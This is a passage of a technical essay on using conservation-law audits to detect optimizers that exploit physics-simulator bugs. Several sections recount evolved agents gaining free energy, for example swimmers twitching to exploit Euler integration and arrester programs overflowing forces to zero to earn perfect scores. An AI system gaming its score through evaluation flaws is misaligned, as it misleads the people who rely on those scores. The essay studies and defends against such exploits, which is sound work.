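The correct speed for the work sum is therefore the average of the speeds at the start and end of each step. Using the starting speed makes the sum too small by F²Δt²/(2m) at every step. For a constant push from rest that lasts N steps, the shortfall is exactly 1/N of the work, so a 50-step push that delivers 10 joules is calculated as 9.8 joules. Using the ending speed gives 10.2 joules.

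In MuJoCo's simplest integrator, multiplying torque by the change in joint angle is equivalent to using the joint speed at the end of the timestep, because the engine updates the velocity first and then moves the joint with the new value. It is therefore no safer than using that speed directly.

Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael measured the effect of calculating work from the power at the start of each step, using Acrobot under a constant torque of one newton-metre. The average residual per step was about 0.0025 joules with a step of 0.05 seconds and 0.0001 joules with a step of 0.01 seconds. This residual shrinks with the square of the step size, while the error from averaging the power at the start and end of each step shrinks with the cube.

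Another experiment, in which the program had to recover the damping in Acrobot's joints from logged motion alone, worked only with averaging. With averaging, the program found a clear answer in 14 of 15 configurations, and its damping values were correct to within 0.33% in all 15. Using only the power at the start of each step, it found a clear answer in 2 of the 15, and its damping values were off by up to 96%.

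Logging too rarely has a similar effect. The engine often applies each policy action over many physics steps, and the torque of a position-controlled motor can change a great deal between them. The work has to be summed over the physics steps, as in *Energy-Regularized Imitation Learning for Force- and Work-Aware Robotic Manipulation* (2026), which trains robot arms to complete tasks with less effort.

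That paper's measure of work would also be wrong for an audit, though, because it takes absolute values. That suits a measure of effort, since a motor also exerts torque when it brakes, but in an energy balance braking removes mechanical energy and has to count as negative.

Engines that report energy use their own conventions. Algoryx's *Energy calculations*, part of the manual for the physics engine AGX, describes a tool that logs each body's potential energy change and dissipation at every step. The tool counts all external forces as dissipative, so an engineer who reads the dissipation column as heat may misclassify useful work. If E includes the energy stored in springs, adding the work done by the spring forces to the balance counts that energy twice.

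The best protection against errors in the audit is to run it on a trajectory known to be correct, because any failure must then come from the audit itself. Gu and Yan put exact reference motions through the same calculations as the predictions, and all 54 passed every test.

### A hopper that gains four joules

For example, a simple hopper might have a 4-kilogram torso on a 1-kilogram leg that a motor slides in and out. It starts at rest in a crouch. After 250 steps of one millisecond, it has just left the floor, with both parts moving upward at 2 metres per second and the torso 10.2 centimetres higher than before. The torso has gained 8 joules of kinetic energy and 4 joules of potential energy, and the leg has gained 2 joules of kinetic energy, for a total of 14 joules.

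The motor did 12.5 joules of work while extending the leg and took back 2.5 while stopping the extension, a net 10 joules. The joint has no friction and the foot didn't slide, so Q is zero and

R = 14 − 10 = 4 joules

An engineer who counted the braking work as positive would have calculated 15 joules of motor work and mistaken the unexplained 4-joule gain for a 1-joule loss.

To find out when the energy appeared, the engineer applies the same formula to shorter stretches of the log.

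| Steps | Change in energy (J) | Motor work (J) | Residual (J) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–119 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| 120–125 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| 126–250 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

The whole residual comes from six steps, during which the torso's energy stayed the same and the leg's rose by 4 joules. The motor was idle, so the energy can't have reached the leg through the joint and must have entered at the foot. Just before step 120, the log shows the foot 8 millimetres below the floor with zero contact force, because the engine had not detected the collision. The contact solver then detected the overlap and pushed the foot out with an average force of 500 newtons, which does 4 joules of work over 8 millimetres.

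The foot sank into the floor without using energy, then gained energy on the way out. A real floor would have resisted the foot as it sank, so sinking would have taken energy. The full energy balance, which includes the work done by the contact solver, sums to zero.

The momentum balance also closes. Over the 250 milliseconds, the logged contact forces supplied 22.25 newton-seconds of upward momentum and gravity removed 12.25. The difference is the 10 newton-seconds the hopper had when it left the ground. This balance only shows that the robot's motion matches the logged forces, so a force that is much too large still passes if the engine applied it.

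In a robot with many joints, finding which link is responsible for an energy imbalance takes more information, because links pass energy to each other. An energy balance for a single link requires the forces at its joints, and a physics engine that works in joint angles can simulate the robot without computing them.

An alternative is MuJoCo's inverse dynamics, which computes the force that must have acted at each joint to produce the observed motion. Subtracting the motor and applied forces leaves the unexplained force at each joint, and MuJoCo's developers suggest using its size as a measure of physics violation. This check would detect a teleporting leg but could miss the hopper's trick, because it calculates contact forces with the engine's own contact model, which also produced the contact force in that trick.

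### Which residual to report

The 4 joules can look large or negligible depending on how the residual is summarized. It averages 0.67 joules per step over the six bad steps, but only 0.016 over all 250 steps, with a root-mean-square value of 0.10. A per-step residual is good at finding short bursts like this one. If a simulator added 0.016 joules at every step, the hopper would gain the same 4 joules, but no single step would stand out, and the error would be visible only in the cumulative residual.

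The cumulative residual at the end of a run can miss an unexplained energy gain that a later unexplained loss cancels. If a faulty landing destroyed 4 joules that friction and damping don't account for, the hopper's residual would return to zero, but the hopper would already have jumped about eight centimetres higher than its motor allowed. A score based on peak height would have counted that extra height. Gu and Yan therefore report the largest absolute value of the cumulative residual over the whole run.

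They also report a root-mean-square torque error, and a run can meet the torque tolerance while far exceeding the energy tolerance. Their tolerances for the speed-controlled linkages are 0.25 newton-metres and 0.05 joules. A constant torque error at the limit, on a crank turning at 3 radians per second for 3 seconds, adds up to 2.25 joules, which is 45 times the energy tolerance. Over a long run, a small force error that always has the same sign adds more to the energy error than a large one that alternates in sign.

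To compare residuals across robots, the engineer has to normalize them. Dividing by the total energy is a poor choice because the zero point of potential energy is arbitrary. The hopper's starting energy is zero if heights are measured from the crouch and many joules if measured from the floor. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael avoid this by measuring how much a conserved quantity varies along the run and dividing by the typical size of the terms in its formula. Without this division, a formula that contains cubes of large velocities would look worse than one made of cosines purely because of its units.

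Dividing the residual by motor work gives 40% for the hopper, which is easy to interpret. Gu and Yan use 1% of work as the tolerance for their spatial mechanisms. This scaling fails for a robot that falls or rolls with its motors off, and it is too lenient over long runs. A robot whose motors do 10,000 joules of work could gain 4 joules from the floor 25 times and still be within 1%. Dividing each hop's residual by the motor work in that hop is better. However the engineer scales the residual, it is meaningful only when compared with the simulator's numerical floor.

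### An early audit of imagined trajectories

Ramesh and Ravindran (2022) applied this energy balance to learned simulators in *Physics-Informed Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained policies inside two kinds of network. One was a standard network that predicted the next state directly, and the other learned the potential energy and the mass matrix, computed the acceleration from the equations of motion and integrated it. They tested both on seven systems without friction or contacts, from a pendulum to a cart with three poles.

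The energy error at each step is the absolute difference between the change in total energy and the work done by the motors, averaged over 10,000 imagined trajectories of 16 steps for each system. The network with built-in mechanics had a much lower energy error on all seven systems. The paper plots these errors as curves but doesn't give numerical values.

A better energy balance coincided with better policies only on the harder tasks. On Acrobot, the standard network's policy failed with an average return of 764, while the mechanics-based network's policy succeeded with 912. On Reacher, both scored about 943, even though the standard network's imagined trajectories were five times less accurate. Ramesh and Ravindran attribute this difference to sensitivity to initial conditions, since small errors grow quickly in Acrobot but not in Reacher.

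This version of the audit has two weaknesses as a test for exploits. The absolute value doesn't distinguish gains from losses, although most robots benefit from gains. An average over 10,000 trajectories can also hide a few with very large errors, the ones an optimizer would search for.

### Conservation checks on simulations that language models write

*PhysCodeBench* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) runs similar checks on simulation programs written by language models. Each program is meant to simulate a described scene, such as a cube sliding down a slope, in the physics engine Genesis. The checks use positions and velocities read directly from the engine. On 102 test scenes with rigid bodies and mechanisms, they cover whichever laws apply to the scene, with a tolerance of 5%.

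The table gives the percentage of checks that each of three systems passed. SMRF, the paper's system, consists of three fine-tuned models that write the program, correct its errors and adjust its physical parameters. The single model is a fine-tuned version of the same base model, used alone.

| Check | SMRF | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum in collisions | 83.7 | 37.5 | 44.8 |
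| Acceleration in free fall or on a slope | 85.0 | 40.2 | 47.2 |
| Energy in elastic collisions | 76.2 | 28.9 | 35.4 |
| Energy in inelastic collisions | 80.7 | 34.6 | 41.4 |
| Average | 81.4 | 35.3 | 42.2 |

These figures include only programs that ran without crashing, so the failures are physics errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so its pass rate is weak evidence about current models. No optimizer selected the trajectories, and the violations are programming mistakes. The benchmark mainly shows that a program can run, look plausible and still break a conservation law.

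One such mistake, which the paper reports its system learned to correct, was a bounciness of 1.4 for a ball. The ball leaves the floor at 1.4 times the speed it arrived with, so each bounce nearly doubles its energy. The elastic-collision check might not catch this because, as described in the appendix, it requires the collision to retain at least 95% of the kinetic energy but sets no upper limit.

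The momentum check divides the change in total momentum by the initial total momentum. This fails when two balls of equal mass approach each other at the same speed, because their initial total momentum is zero. Dividing by the sum of the magnitudes of the balls' initial momenta would avoid this.

The free-fall check catches an error that no energy balance computed with the program's own values can find. If a program sets gravity to 50 metres per second squared, a falling ball still conserves energy exactly, because its potential energy and its acceleration use the same wrong value. The ball fails the free-fall check, a reference check in which Xie and colleagues compare the acceleration with the real value of g.

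## Exploits that break a conservation law

Much of the evidence on exploits that break a conservation law comes from evolutionary search, because researchers in that field recorded the exploits they found. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) contains 32 first-hand accounts. Lehman, Clune and colleagues chose the best of 90 submissions, so the collection shows what can happen but not how often.

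The original researchers found these exploits by watching the motion or by distrusting a score that looked too good. The accounts contain no force logs, so most of the audits below use illustrative numbers to reconstruct what a conservation check would have shown.

### Free energy from twitching

When Karl Sims first evolved swimming creatures, some moved at unrealistic speeds by quickly twitching small body parts. Lehman and colleagues trace this to the simulator's integrator, a simple Euler method that worked well for typical motion but accumulated errors when parts moved fast.

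A mass on a spring shows where the energy comes from. Let x be its position, v its velocity, ω its natural frequency in radians per second and h the time step. The explicit Euler method computes both new values from the old ones:

x′ = x + hv

v′ = v − hω²x

The energy is ½m(v² + ω²x²). Substituting the new values, the cross terms cancel and leave

v′² + ω²x′² = (1 + h²ω²)(v² + ω²x²)

Each step of Euler's method multiplies the energy by 1 + (hω)², wherever the mass is in its swing. On a graph of v against ωx, the true motion follows a circle whose squared radius is proportional to the energy. Euler's method moves along the tangent instead, which always leads outside the circle, to a higher energy.

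The table gives the factor by which the energy grows in one second.

| Frequency (rad/s) | Step of 0.01 s | Step of 0.001 s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 1.001 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 1.11 |
| 20 | 50 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 5 billion | 12 |

An engineer who tests the simulator on slow paddling sees a 1% error and may well accept it. But as long as hω is small, the energy grows at a rate of about ω²h per second, so increasing the frequency tenfold increases the growth rate a hundredfold.

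This also explains why the parts were small. Sims's joints had restoring springs at the ends of their range, and the square of the natural frequency is the joint's stiffness divided by the part's inertia. Halving every dimension of a part divides its inertia by 32 (8 from the mass and 4 from the squared length). The growth rate is then 32 times as high with the same spring, or 8 times as high if the spring weakens in proportion to the part's cross-section.

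Drag offers another route to free energy, because Euler's method applies the drag computed at the start of the step for the whole step. For a free flipper of mass m this gives

v′ = v(1 − hkA/m)

where k is the drag constant and A the area. Take a thin flipper of 0.1 kilograms and 0.1 square metres, with k = 100 in metric units and a step of 0.03 seconds. Then hkA/m is 3 and v′ is −2v. The flipper should have lost 95% of its speed, but instead it reverses direction and moves twice as fast, with four times the energy. Small, thin parts are again the worst affected, because they have the most area per kilogram. Lehman and colleagues don't say which force Sims's swimmers exploited, and it may have been both.

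The energy balance fails, leaving a positive residual that builds up for as long as the twitching continues. A swimmer at a steady speed shows why the heat term matters. Suppose its muscles do 2 joules of work per second and drag removes 5, while its mechanical energy stays constant. A check of mechanical energy alone would miss the error, but the residual is 0 − 2 + 5 = 3 joules per second.

The energy stops growing if the integrator makes a small change: it updates the velocity first and then moves the mass with the new velocity, as MuJoCo's simplest integrator does. At 10 radians per second and a step of 0.01 seconds, the energy then stays within about 5% of a fixed value. The simulator that Sims described in 1994 used a fourth-order Runge–Kutta method that adjusts the step using an estimate of the error. Even with a fixed step, a standard fourth-order Runge–Kutta method would lose only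 about a millionth of the energy in one second of the same motion.

Integrators can also lose energy they should conserve. Implicit Euler, which computes both updates from the new values, divides the energy by 1 + (hω)² at every step, so the residual is negative.

### Contacts that push too hard

Sims's jumping creatures exploited a bug in collision handling. If they touched the corners of two of their own body parts together in a certain way, the resulting error threw them into the air.

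Two different faults could have this effect, and the momentum balance distinguishes them. Suppose a 2-kilogram creature leaves the floor at 3 metres per second, with 6 newton-seconds of upward momentum and 9 joules of kinetic energy. If the engine pushed one body part up without pushing the other down, the log contains no matching force from the floor, and nearly all of the 6 newton-seconds are unexplained. If the engine pushed the two parts apart equally but much too hard, the lower part pressed on the floor and the floor pushed back. The momentum then balances, and the fault shows up only as an energy residual of 9 joules. In both cases the residual appears within the few steps in which the corners touch.

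In other runs, Sims's creatures grew paddles and moved by hitting themselves with them, which worked because of an error in how the simulator conserved momentum. An energy check could have missed this. Suppose a 1-kilogram paddle moving at 2 metres per second strikes a 9-kilogram body at rest and stops. The paddle loses 2 newton-seconds of momentum, so the body should gain 2. If a faulty engine gives it 4, the total momentum doubles, but the kinetic energy still falls from 2 joules to 0.9. Real collisions also lose energy, so this one would pass a test that flags only energy gains. A momentum check would show a residual of 2 newton-seconds in the direction of the blow, recurring with every stroke.

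Nick Cheney and colleagues later evolved soft robots made of small cells. To save computing time, their simulator based its time step on the number of cells, with shorter steps for larger bodies. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells, which therefore had a long time step. Their bottom cells sank into the ground between steps before the engine detected a collision, and the engine then pushed them out with a large force. This made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground.

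The fault is the same as in the hopper that gained four joules, and a short calculation shows how much the time step matters. A cell of mass m that hits the ground at speed v can travel up to vh into it before the engine reacts. If the engine then applies a spring force of stiffness k, the spring holds energy that the cell never supplied, up to

½k(vh)²

Dividing this gain by the cell's kinetic energy, ½mv², gives kh²/m. Since k/m is the square of the cell's natural frequency ω on the contact spring, this equals (hω)², the same factor as in explicit Euler. For a 10-gram cell and a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, the largest gain per impact is 10% with a one-millisecond step and 90% with a three-millisecond step, so evolution could increase the gain ninefold by reducing the number of cells.

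The energy residual is positive and comes in bursts, one each time a cell leaves the ground. The momentum balance closes, as it did for the hopper. Cheney's team increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum body size and changed the calculation of the time step. The last change addresses the cause most directly, since a minimum size only rules out the bodies that had exploited it so far.

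For some contact errors, the inequalities on contact forces are a better test than energy. During the development of the video game *NERO*, a bug in the game engine let simulated robots evolve a wiggle that carried them up vertical walls. Nothing presses the robot against the wall, so the wall exerts no lasting normal force and therefore no lasting friction to hold the robot up. A 50-kilogram robot that stays on the wall therefore has about 490 newton-seconds of unexplained upward momentum for every second. If the log contains a friction force large enough to support the robot, that force exceeds the friction limit.

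Contact artifacts also occur in standard robot benchmarks, where they are harder to distinguish from ordinary numerical error.

### A braking force of zero

In 1997 Robert Feldt used evolution to write control programs for an arrester, a machine that stops a landing aircraft by braking a cable hooked to it. Nearly perfect programs appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. Feldt found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm and began to suspect the simulator. According to Lehman and colleagues, the programs had produced forces so large that the calculation overflowed and returned zero. A force of zero puts no stress on the aircraft, the cable or the pilot, so the programs received a perfect score.

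How an audit would detect this depends on whether the false zero also entered the calculation of the aircraft's motion. The scoring rules suggest that it didn't. *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998) describes a version of the simulator that computes the aircraft's position, speed, deceleration and forces every 62.5 milliseconds. A program loses points if the aircraft fails to stop within 335 metres, if the cable force exceeds 360 kilonewtons, if the pilot experiences more than 2.8 g, or if the force on the hook exceeds the aircraft's structural limit. An aircraft with no braking force would run off the end, which incurs at least 80% of the maximum penalty for stopping distance. If the 1997 version scored programs in the same way, a near-perfect score means that the aircraft stopped.

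Take an aircraft of 10,000 kilograms landing at 70 metres per second, well within the range Feldt tested. It has 700,000 newton-seconds of momentum. Suppose a huge braking force stops it in a single step, but the log records that force as zero. With forward as the positive direction, the momentum residual is

R_p = 0 − 700,000 − 0 = −700,000 newton-seconds

The energy residual is also negative, at −24.5 million joules. Stopping the aircraft in 62.5 milliseconds would require a force of 11.2 million newtons, about 31 times the cable's limit, and would subject the pilot to 114 g. The engineer can detect the problem without knowing the mass, because the logged speed falls by 70 metres per second while the logged deceleration is zero.

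If the zero did enter the motion, the momentum balance would not reveal it, because the aircraft would roll on at constant speed with no force acting on it, as Newton's second law requires. The engineer would have to compare the force with the brake pressure the program commanded. High pressure on a turning drum with no braking force contradicts the force law of the brake, though it violates no conservation law.

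A later paper, *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases* (Feldt, 1999), tested 400 evolved programs on 10,000 landings each, and none exceeded the cable limit. Feldt suggested that a weaker, cheaper cable might be enough, but the result could also mean that the logged forces are wrong. If those landings pass the same momentum-balance check, the engineer can rule out a force missing from the log.

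Arithmetic faults can also disable the audit. In standard floating-point arithmetic, a number too large to represent becomes infinity, and subtracting infinity from infinity gives a special value called "not a number". Any test of whether this value is greater than a limit returns false, so a program that flags a trajectory only when its residual exceeds the tolerance would pass one whose residual is not a number. The audit should check that every entry is finite before it computes anything.

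Feldt calls it crucial that the evaluation environment be free of errors, since every evolved program depends on it.

### Correct code for a flawed contact law

The exploits described so far all depend on faulty code or a time step that is too long. But an engine can also create energy by correctly applying a textbook rule.

Under Newton's rule of restitution, two bodies separate at a fixed fraction e of their approach speed, measured perpendicular to the surface. A value of 1 means a perfect bounce, and a ball dropped straight down cannot gain energy at any value up to 1. In 1985 Thomas Kane and David Levinson used the example of a double pendulum striking the ground to show that the rule can create energy when the surface has friction.

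A single rod is enough to show the effect. A uniform 1-kilogram rod, tilted at 45 degrees with its lower end on the right, moves down at 1 metre per second and left at 0.5, without rotating. Its kinetic energy is 0.625 joules. When its lower tip hits the floor, an upward push also turns the rod and so swings the tip to the right. If Pₙ is the upward impulse and Pₜ the rightward impulse from friction, the tip's velocity changes by

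Δ(rightward) = 2.5 Pₜ + 1.5 Pₙ

Δ(upward) = 1.5 Pₜ + 2.5 Pₙ

Let the friction coefficient be 1. At first the tip slides left, so friction pushes it right as hard as the floor pushes it up. After an upward impulse of 0.125 newton-seconds, the sliding stops and the tip is moving down at 0.5 metres per second. The tip then sticks to the floor. The floor's upward push would otherwise swing it right, so friction reverses and pushes left with 0.6 times the upward force. With e = 1, Newton's rule requires the tip to leave at 1 metre per second. Reaching that speed takes a total upward impulse of 1.06 newton-seconds, with a net friction impulse of 0.44 newton-seconds to the left.

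The rod ends up with 0.734 joules, a gain of 17%. Its tip doesn't bounce higher than a perfect bounce allows, and friction stays within its limit. The extra energy comes from the floor's upward push, which absorbs 0.17 joules while the tip slows down and returns 0.31 while it speeds up again. Newton's rule fixes the final speed without accounting for the fact that friction helped stop the tip. The rod still gains 0.05 joules from an imperfect bounce with e = 0.9, and begins to lose energy only when e is near 0.8.

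In 1990 William Stronge proposed defining restitution by energy instead. Under his rule, the perpendicular force absorbs energy and then returns a share of it equal to the square of the coefficient. With a coefficient of 1, the rod's tip now leaves at 0.74 metres per second, and the rod ends up with 0.594 joules. It has lost 0.031 joules, which equals the heat produced while the tip was sliding. The drawback is that the engine has to follow the friction through the impact and can't just set the final speed.

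The momentum balance closes under either rule. Under Newton's rule, the energy residual is positive and appears in the single step that contains the impact. The residual is 0.11 joules if the log records only the energies before and after, and 0.14 joules, the full excess supplied by the floor, if it also records the 0.03 joules of heat. Even the smaller residual is enough to show a violation. An optimizer could gain energy repeatedly with a gait that taps a stiff, tilted leg on the floor.

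### What people catch by watching

Viewers can spot many of these exploits without computing a balance. *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, the video that accompanies Sims (1994), includes outtakes in which the creatures had found unexpected ways to cheat. But people can't watch every trajectory in a large search, and automated viewers were unreliable in one test. *Runtime Failure Hunting for Physics Engine Based Software Systems* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 1,000 video game clips, half of which had a physics failure. The best method classified 69.2% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. It relied on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024, so current models may do considerably better.

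Violations of gravity, such as a police car hovering above a street, were the most common failures in these clips, at 40%. With a force log, checking the momentum balance detects a hovering car as easily as it detects the robot that hung motionless in mid-air.

Motion can also look wrong without breaking any law. In 1996 David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen evolved neural networks to move a simulated robot arm to a target, unaware that a change to the simulator had disabled the arm's main motor. The arm slowly turned its elbow away from the target and then whipped it back, which turned the entire robot toward the target. It repeated this until it reached the target. Lehman and colleagues count this as an unexpected solution.

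If the elbow is the only powered joint, the angular momentum balance also requires friction at the base for the robot to make progress. Without friction, the angle of the base depends only on the angle of the elbow, so the base returns to where it started every time the elbow does. The friction must hold the base during the slow movement and let it turn during the fast one. The trick is legitimate if the log contains such a friction torque. Otherwise, the simulator has an error that a viewer would probably not notice.

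### Searching for faults on purpose

Developers can also look for such faults before an optimizer exploits them. *PHYFU* (Xiao, Liu and Wang, 2023) used fuzzing, which feeds a program many varied inputs to expose errors. It tested four physics engines that also compute gradients: Brax, Warp, Taichi and Nimble. Each engine simulated bouncing balls and one scene of its own, such as a robot arm or a snake made of rods.

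PhyFu uses physical laws to test a physics engine without computing energy or momentum. It starts from a state, applies random forces and records the final state. It then shifts the starting state slightly and uses the engine's gradients to adjust it, trying to reach the recorded final state. If the final states match but the starting states differ, PhyFu reports an error in the simulation, because it assumes a system in which only one starting state can lead to a given final state. If the final states never match, it reports an error in the gradients.

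In 80,000 tests, 5,932 inputs triggered an error report. Xiao and colleagues regard 341 of these as possible false alarms because they show no clearly wrong pattern. The reports don't each correspond to a separate bug. The researchers had traced seven underlying causes by the time they published, with help from the engines' developers.

The method has to exclude friction. If two blocks slide across a rough table at different speeds from different starting points, both can come to rest in the same place, so a correct simulation would look like an error. Xiao and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that many simulations set friction to zero anyway. But it is a serious restriction for legged robots, which can't walk without friction.

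PhyFu's test would also miss the exploit used by Sims's swimmers. Explicit Euler makes an oscillator's energy grow, but it never takes two different starting states to the same end state, so PhyFu's test of the simulation would find nothing wrong. Many of the errors PhyFu does find don't show up in any balance. For bouncing balls in Brax, 679 inputs revealed gradients of the wrong size and 145 revealed wrong positions. In Taichi, a compiler error produced wrong gradients although the simulated motion was correct. Such an error can mislead a planner that relies on gradients, but the trajectory the planner returns still obeys the simulator's physics.

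A bug in the Nimble physics engine is closer to the exploits above. When several objects collided at once, the engine applied the collision impulses twice. Xiao and colleagues report that this doubled the total momentum, but doubling the impulses wouldn't by itself change the total momentum of two free bodies, because equal and opposite impulses still cancel when both are doubled.

Doubling the impulse in a collision can add energy even though it conserves momentum. Suppose a 1-kilogram ball moving at 1 metre per second hits an identical ball at rest. In a perfect bounce, the first ball stops and the second moves off at 1 metre per second. With a doubled impulse, the first ball moves back at 1 metre per second and the second moves forward at 2. The total momentum is still 1 newton-second, but the kinetic energy has risen from 0.5 joules to 2.5.

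Doubling the impulse changes a restitution coefficient of e to 1 + 2e. Balls that should stick together (e = 0) therefore bounce apart elastically, with no change in total momentum or energy, and only a comparison with the coefficient the user set would reveal the fault. For any higher e, the energy residual is positive and appears at the collision.

Li and colleagues argue that fuzzers like PhyFu struggle with faults that arise from interactions between an engine and the application built on it. Box riding in hide-and-seek was a fault of that kind. PhyFu also prioritizes inputs that are far from those that caused no error, whether or not an error would raise anyone's score. A developer could keep this kind of search but target the energy residual, which would steer the search toward faults that supply free energy.

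PhyFu found that Brax checked for contact only at the end of each time step. A user had independently reported the same problem after getting poor results from training an agent.

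## Telling an exploit from ordinary numerical error

Every simulator that advances in steps leaves some residual on ordinary motion. A balance that fails to close therefore isn't enough to show that an optimizer is exploiting the simulator. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The residual exceeds the numerical floor.
2. The residual is larger on the trajectories the optimizer chose than on comparable ordinary ones.
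3. The score depends on the violation.
4. Repairing the fault removes the gain.

A residual above the floor shows only that the simulator or the audit has an error. If the optimizer's chosen trajectories have larger residuals than ordinary ones, they trigger the error more, but that could be just because they move fast. The last two premises connect the error to the score.

### Measuring the numerical floor

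To estimate the floor, the engineer runs ordinary motions in the same simulator with the same settings, using random torques or a simple hand-written controller, and computes each run's residual. The limit should be a high percentile of these residuals, because many harmless runs exceed the average. Even at the 99th percentile, about ten of every 1,000 harmless trajectories will exceed the limit.

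The numerical error floor depends on the motion. Integration error usually grows with speed, so almost any fast motion will exceed a floor measured on slow ones and be flagged. A good test is to rerun the same actions with a smaller time step and see whether the residual shrinks as integration error should.

Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael measured energy drift in Acrobot, a double pendulum, by letting it swing freely for 40 seconds. The drift was 0.065% with steps of 0.2 seconds and about 950 times smaller with steps of 0.05 seconds, which is consistent with its fourth-order Runge–Kutta integrator.

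Gymnasium, the software library that distributes Acrobot, also offers a variant that omits one velocity-dependent term from the equations of motion. In that variant, the energy drift levels off near 0.017% as the time step shrinks, because the variant's equations don't conserve energy. An engineer who tried only one step size could easily mistake this drift for integrator error.

A shrinking residual doesn't rule out an exploit, though. The energy that Karl Sims's swimmers gained by twitching was ordinary integration error and would have shrunk too, so the engineer also has to look at the score.

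| Residual at a smaller step | Score at a smaller step | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| shrinks | about the same | ordinary integration error |
| shrinks | falls | the motion exploits the step size |
| about the same | about the same | a fault in the equations, the contact law or the audit |

In the last case the trajectory may still be an exploit, but the engineer has to find and repair some other fault to know.

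The rerun is a fair comparison only if each logged torque acts for the same simulated time as before. If the time step drops from 2 milliseconds to 0.5, each torque has to last four steps.

### Reruns of chaotic systems

In some systems, the score can fall at a smaller step for a reason unrelated to exploitation. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael encountered this problem when comparing 350 pairs of software releases across eleven standard simulated systems. They gave both releases in each pair identical starting states and actions, then looked for differences in the motion. They found no sign of changed physics in any pair. In 275 pairs, all from simple control tasks, the results were identical to the last bit.

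InvertedDoublePendulum, in which a moving cart balances two linked rods, only appeared to be an exception. In thirteen pairs, the two releases differed by at most 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ after the first step, which is rounding error. In the most closely traced pair, the difference grew tenfold about every 32 steps and reached 0.06 by step 400. The model files were identical, and the system's chaotic dynamics had amplified the rounding error.

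Changing the step size disturbs the motion far more than rounding does, so the two runs separate even sooner. The robot may fall over in the rerun, and the engineer may wrongly conclude that the robot's original score depended on the larger step.

One remedy is to restart the rerun from a logged state every few dozen steps and compare the residuals within each short stretch. The other is to put ordinary trajectories through the same rerun. If their scores fall as much as those of the optimizer-selected trajectories, the fall isn't evidence of an exploit.

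### When the floor hides the fault

A high floor can also hide a large error. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael changed Acrobot's physical constants one at a time in the simulator and computed the energy with the correct constants, which makes this a reference check. The computed energy should vary along the run when the simulator uses a wrong constant. The table shows how large the error in a constant had to be before their statistical test detected it.

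| Step (s) | Energy drift with correct constants | Smallest error caught in the second link's mass | Smallest error caught in the first link's length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (as shipped) | 0.36% | none, up to 30% | none, up to 30% |
| 0.05 | 0.0004% | 0.1% or less | 0.1% or less |
| 0.01 | 0.000002% | 0.1% or less | 0.1% or less |

The drift is larger than in the free-swing test partly because these runs lasted 100 seconds. At the shipped step, it hides even a link that is 30% too heavy. Yet a 1% error in the first link's length changed the trajectory by up to 1.6 radians per second. A direct comparison with a correct simulator reveals this immediately, but an engineer looking for exploits rarely has one.

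Drift this large can hide an optimizer's exploit, because any exploit that adds less energy than the drift will pass the check. The most useful preparation for an audit is probably to reduce the time step until the drift is well below any energy gain that would matter to the score.

Errors in the log can also limit how small a violation an audit can detect. Reacher's mistimed fingertip position was off by about 6 × 10⁻⁹, while the identity cos²θ + sin²θ = 1 held to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ in the same log. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael's statistical test ignores residuals below 10⁻⁸ and would have missed the error. They noticed it because two constraints on the same data differed so much in accuracy. The discrepancy appeared in all six software configurations they installed, so an audit that relies on these logged observations can't resolve anything much smaller than 10⁻⁸.

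A much larger residual on Reacher turned out to be harmless. About 4.5% of the randomly sampled arm positions were beyond the elbow's joint limit. The engine correctly pushed the joint back during the step, which raised the largest residual to 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, about 40,000 times the typical value.

### Comparing chosen with ordinary trajectories

Optimizers tend to pick fast motions with hard impacts, which have larger residuals in any simulator. To show that the optimizer favours the fault itself, the engineer needs to compare its trajectories with ordinary ones that have similar speeds and contacts. For a running robot, these could come from policies that run equally fast but were trained on a different score. The engineer can also plot the residual against speed over the course of the search. If the residual at a given speed keeps rising, faster motion can't explain the increase.

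A rank test can then compare the two groups. Suppose the engineer has eight chosen and eight ordinary trajectories, each with one residual. If the groups don't really differ, all 12,870 ways of dividing the sixteen residuals into two groups of eight are equally likely. The chance that the eight largest all belong to the chosen trajectories is 1 in 12,870, or about 0.008%.

Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael used this kind of test to compare a suspect simulator with a reference system. They injected fifteen faults into their own versions of Acrobot and Reacher. Seven were wrong constants, such as a mass of 1.3 instead of 1.0. Two changed the equations of motion, one by dropping a term and the other by adding a small constant torque. Two made the integration cruder, one by restoring the 0.2-second time step that Acrobot ships with. The remaining four corrupted the logged observations, for example by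 swapping two entries.

The table compares their test with four others. Three of these check for any difference between the two simulators' logged states: a kernel test (MMD), a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each coordinate, and a neural network trained to tell the two logs apart. The fourth compares the logs row by row, so it works only if both simulators start from identical states. The noiseless results come from runs started independently, and the noisy results come from runs with identical starts and measurement noise of 0.001.

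| Method | Faults detected without noise (of 15) | False alarms without noise (of 2) | Faults detected with noise (of 15) | False alarms with noise (of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank test on residuals | 15 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Kernel test on states | 12 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on states | 10 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| Neural network on states | 12 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Row-by-row difference | not applicable | not applicable | 15 | 0 |

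All three tests on states flagged a correct Acrobot that differed from the reference only in its random starting states. Such false alarms matter most when detecting exploits. An optimizer's trajectories always visit different states from ordinary ones, so these tests would flag almost any successful policy. Changing the starting states of a correct simulator barely affects a residual, because a residual depends on whether the motion obeys the law.

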